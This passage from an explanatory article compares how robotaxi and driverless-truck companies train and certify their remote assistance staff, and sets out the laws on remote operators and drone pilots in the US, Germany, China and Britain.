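A driving test would also miss the inattention that develops with use. The Dutch test lasts about 30 minutes, and a candidate can easily watch the road that long, but the drivers who borrowed Volvos and Teslas became less attentive over weeks. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest covering sustained attention in training instead, but a course before the test would also come too early, because the habit forms afterwards. A follow-up lesson after a month or two with the car would be closer to when drivers need it.

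### How companies train remote staff

Robotaxi and driverless truck companies decide for themselves how to train the people who assist their vehicles. In early 2026, seven of them described their methods in letters to Senator Markey.

| Company | Training it describes | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice and skill assessments | US licence and at least five years' driving history |
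| May Mobility | A course of several days and simulations, then live vehicles on private roads and supervised work on public ones | US licence |
| Motional | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | A qualification programme, without details | US licence |
| Tesla | Classes, time behind the wheel and simulated cases, with a pass mark | US licence held for at least three years |
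| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations of real events and supervised live work | Licence from the country where the person works |
| Zoox | Training to state and industry standards, with more when its tools or service area change | Valid licence |

Waymo divides its qualifications the most finely. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it, and the software gives them only the tools they have qualified to use. Testing each type separately fits the evidence that skill at one task may not carry over to another. Only senior staff in the US deal with collisions and the police. All agents must requalify every six months.

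Even with requalification at fixed intervals, an agent's knowledge could be out of date for almost six months if an update changes how the car behaves a week after the agent requalifies. Zoox deals with this more directly by retraining people when tools change, although its letter does not mention changes in how the car drives.

The companies also respond to mistakes differently. Waymo immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake and requires retraining. This stops the agent from repeating the error before being retrained, but it could discourage people from admitting mistakes that nobody else has noticed. Aurora investigates why the person made the error and may change its tools or procedures. It also has a policy against punishing people who report safety concerns. May Mobility turns sessions that staff handled poorly into simulations for others to practise on.

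The letters describe how companies train people but give no pass rates or error rates that would show how well the training works. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidelines. Such an audit is useful for checking that a company follows its procedures, but it does not show that the procedures produce good decisions.

Tesla checks its staff partly by reviewing random requests, and Waymo also reviews a sample. Random samples may contain few of the cases that matter. If one proposed plan in 100 is unsound, a random sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none, in which case an assistant who approves everything would get a perfect score. Companies could avoid this by mixing known bad plans into simulated work and scoring the responses to them separately.

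Waymo also measures how quickly staff handle requests. Speed matters to a passenger in a stopped car, but a response-time target could discourage staff from taking the extra look at a side camera that would reveal a second worker behind the rubbish lorry.

### Does a driving licence matter?

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises Waymo for employing remote assistants in the Philippines who need only a Philippine driving licence. They make up about half of Waymo's remote assistants. The concern is reasonable, because traffic rules differ between countries and a licence test is one way to check that someone knows them. Waymo replies that it teaches these staff the rules that apply where its cars drive, and that they do not handle the most complex tasks.

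But a licence is only a minimum. The agent who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was in Michigan, where Waymo's staff must hold a licence. The agent had to judge what was visible in a picture, and knowing the law on school buses would not have helped with that. A short test with real camera images would be better evidence of that ability than any licence. Waymo does screen applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is closer to what the task demands.

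Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* reports Cummings' view that robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the military made early on with drones. The armed forces changed their training once they better understood which knowledge and skills drone operators needed. They also learned that training cannot make up for bad controls. In one case, operators shut down a drone's engine when they meant to launch a missile.

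The comparison with drone crews fits remote driving better than remote assistance, because a drone crew controls its aircraft directly. But delay can affect both jobs. Cummings describes a Waymo agent who told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow on the video, although it had already turned red. Trainees should therefore learn that the video is delayed and which answers can become wrong while they are typing.

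### What the law requires

Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the US, but some states have their own rules. Zoox told Markey that its training meets section 227.38(f) of California's motor vehicle regulations. Axios's report that no regulations govern the qualifications of robotaxis' remote operators is therefore too broad.

Germany's 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. China's 2023 trial guidelines for automated transport services limit each remote safety officer to three driverless taxis. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing companies that run vehicles with nobody in charge on board, and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. The Law Commission found no express rule in Britain that a driver must be inside the vehicle,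 according to Hardin and colleagues. It suggested that remote drivers should work in the same country as the vehicle, and recommended special training, regular health checks and frequent breaks.

Drone rules are older and more settled. In the US, most people who fly small drones commercially must pass a written test but not a flight test. Britain and Germany require an online test for many simple flights and further qualifications for riskier ones. China has required a licence for all but the lightest civil drones since 2024. Governments revise these rules often, so an employer should check the current text.

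An engineering degree shows technical knowledge, and a written drone test mostly shows knowledge of airspace and regulations, but neither shows that a person can supervise a particular machine through a particular screen. A regulator could check for that ability by requiring each company to test staff on the company's own system, including on staged failures, and to report the results.

The rules for private drivers are looser still. Wang and colleagues say there are no widely agreed standards for training people to use automated cars, though they report that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Britain's transport department has suggested lessons in the car and demonstrations at the dealer, and the association of North American licensing authorities recommends adding automation to driver education.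 Lessons for learners would not reach a taxi driver who passed the test twenty years ago. In most places that driver can buy an automated car and use it the same day, with no training beyond whatever the dealer provides.
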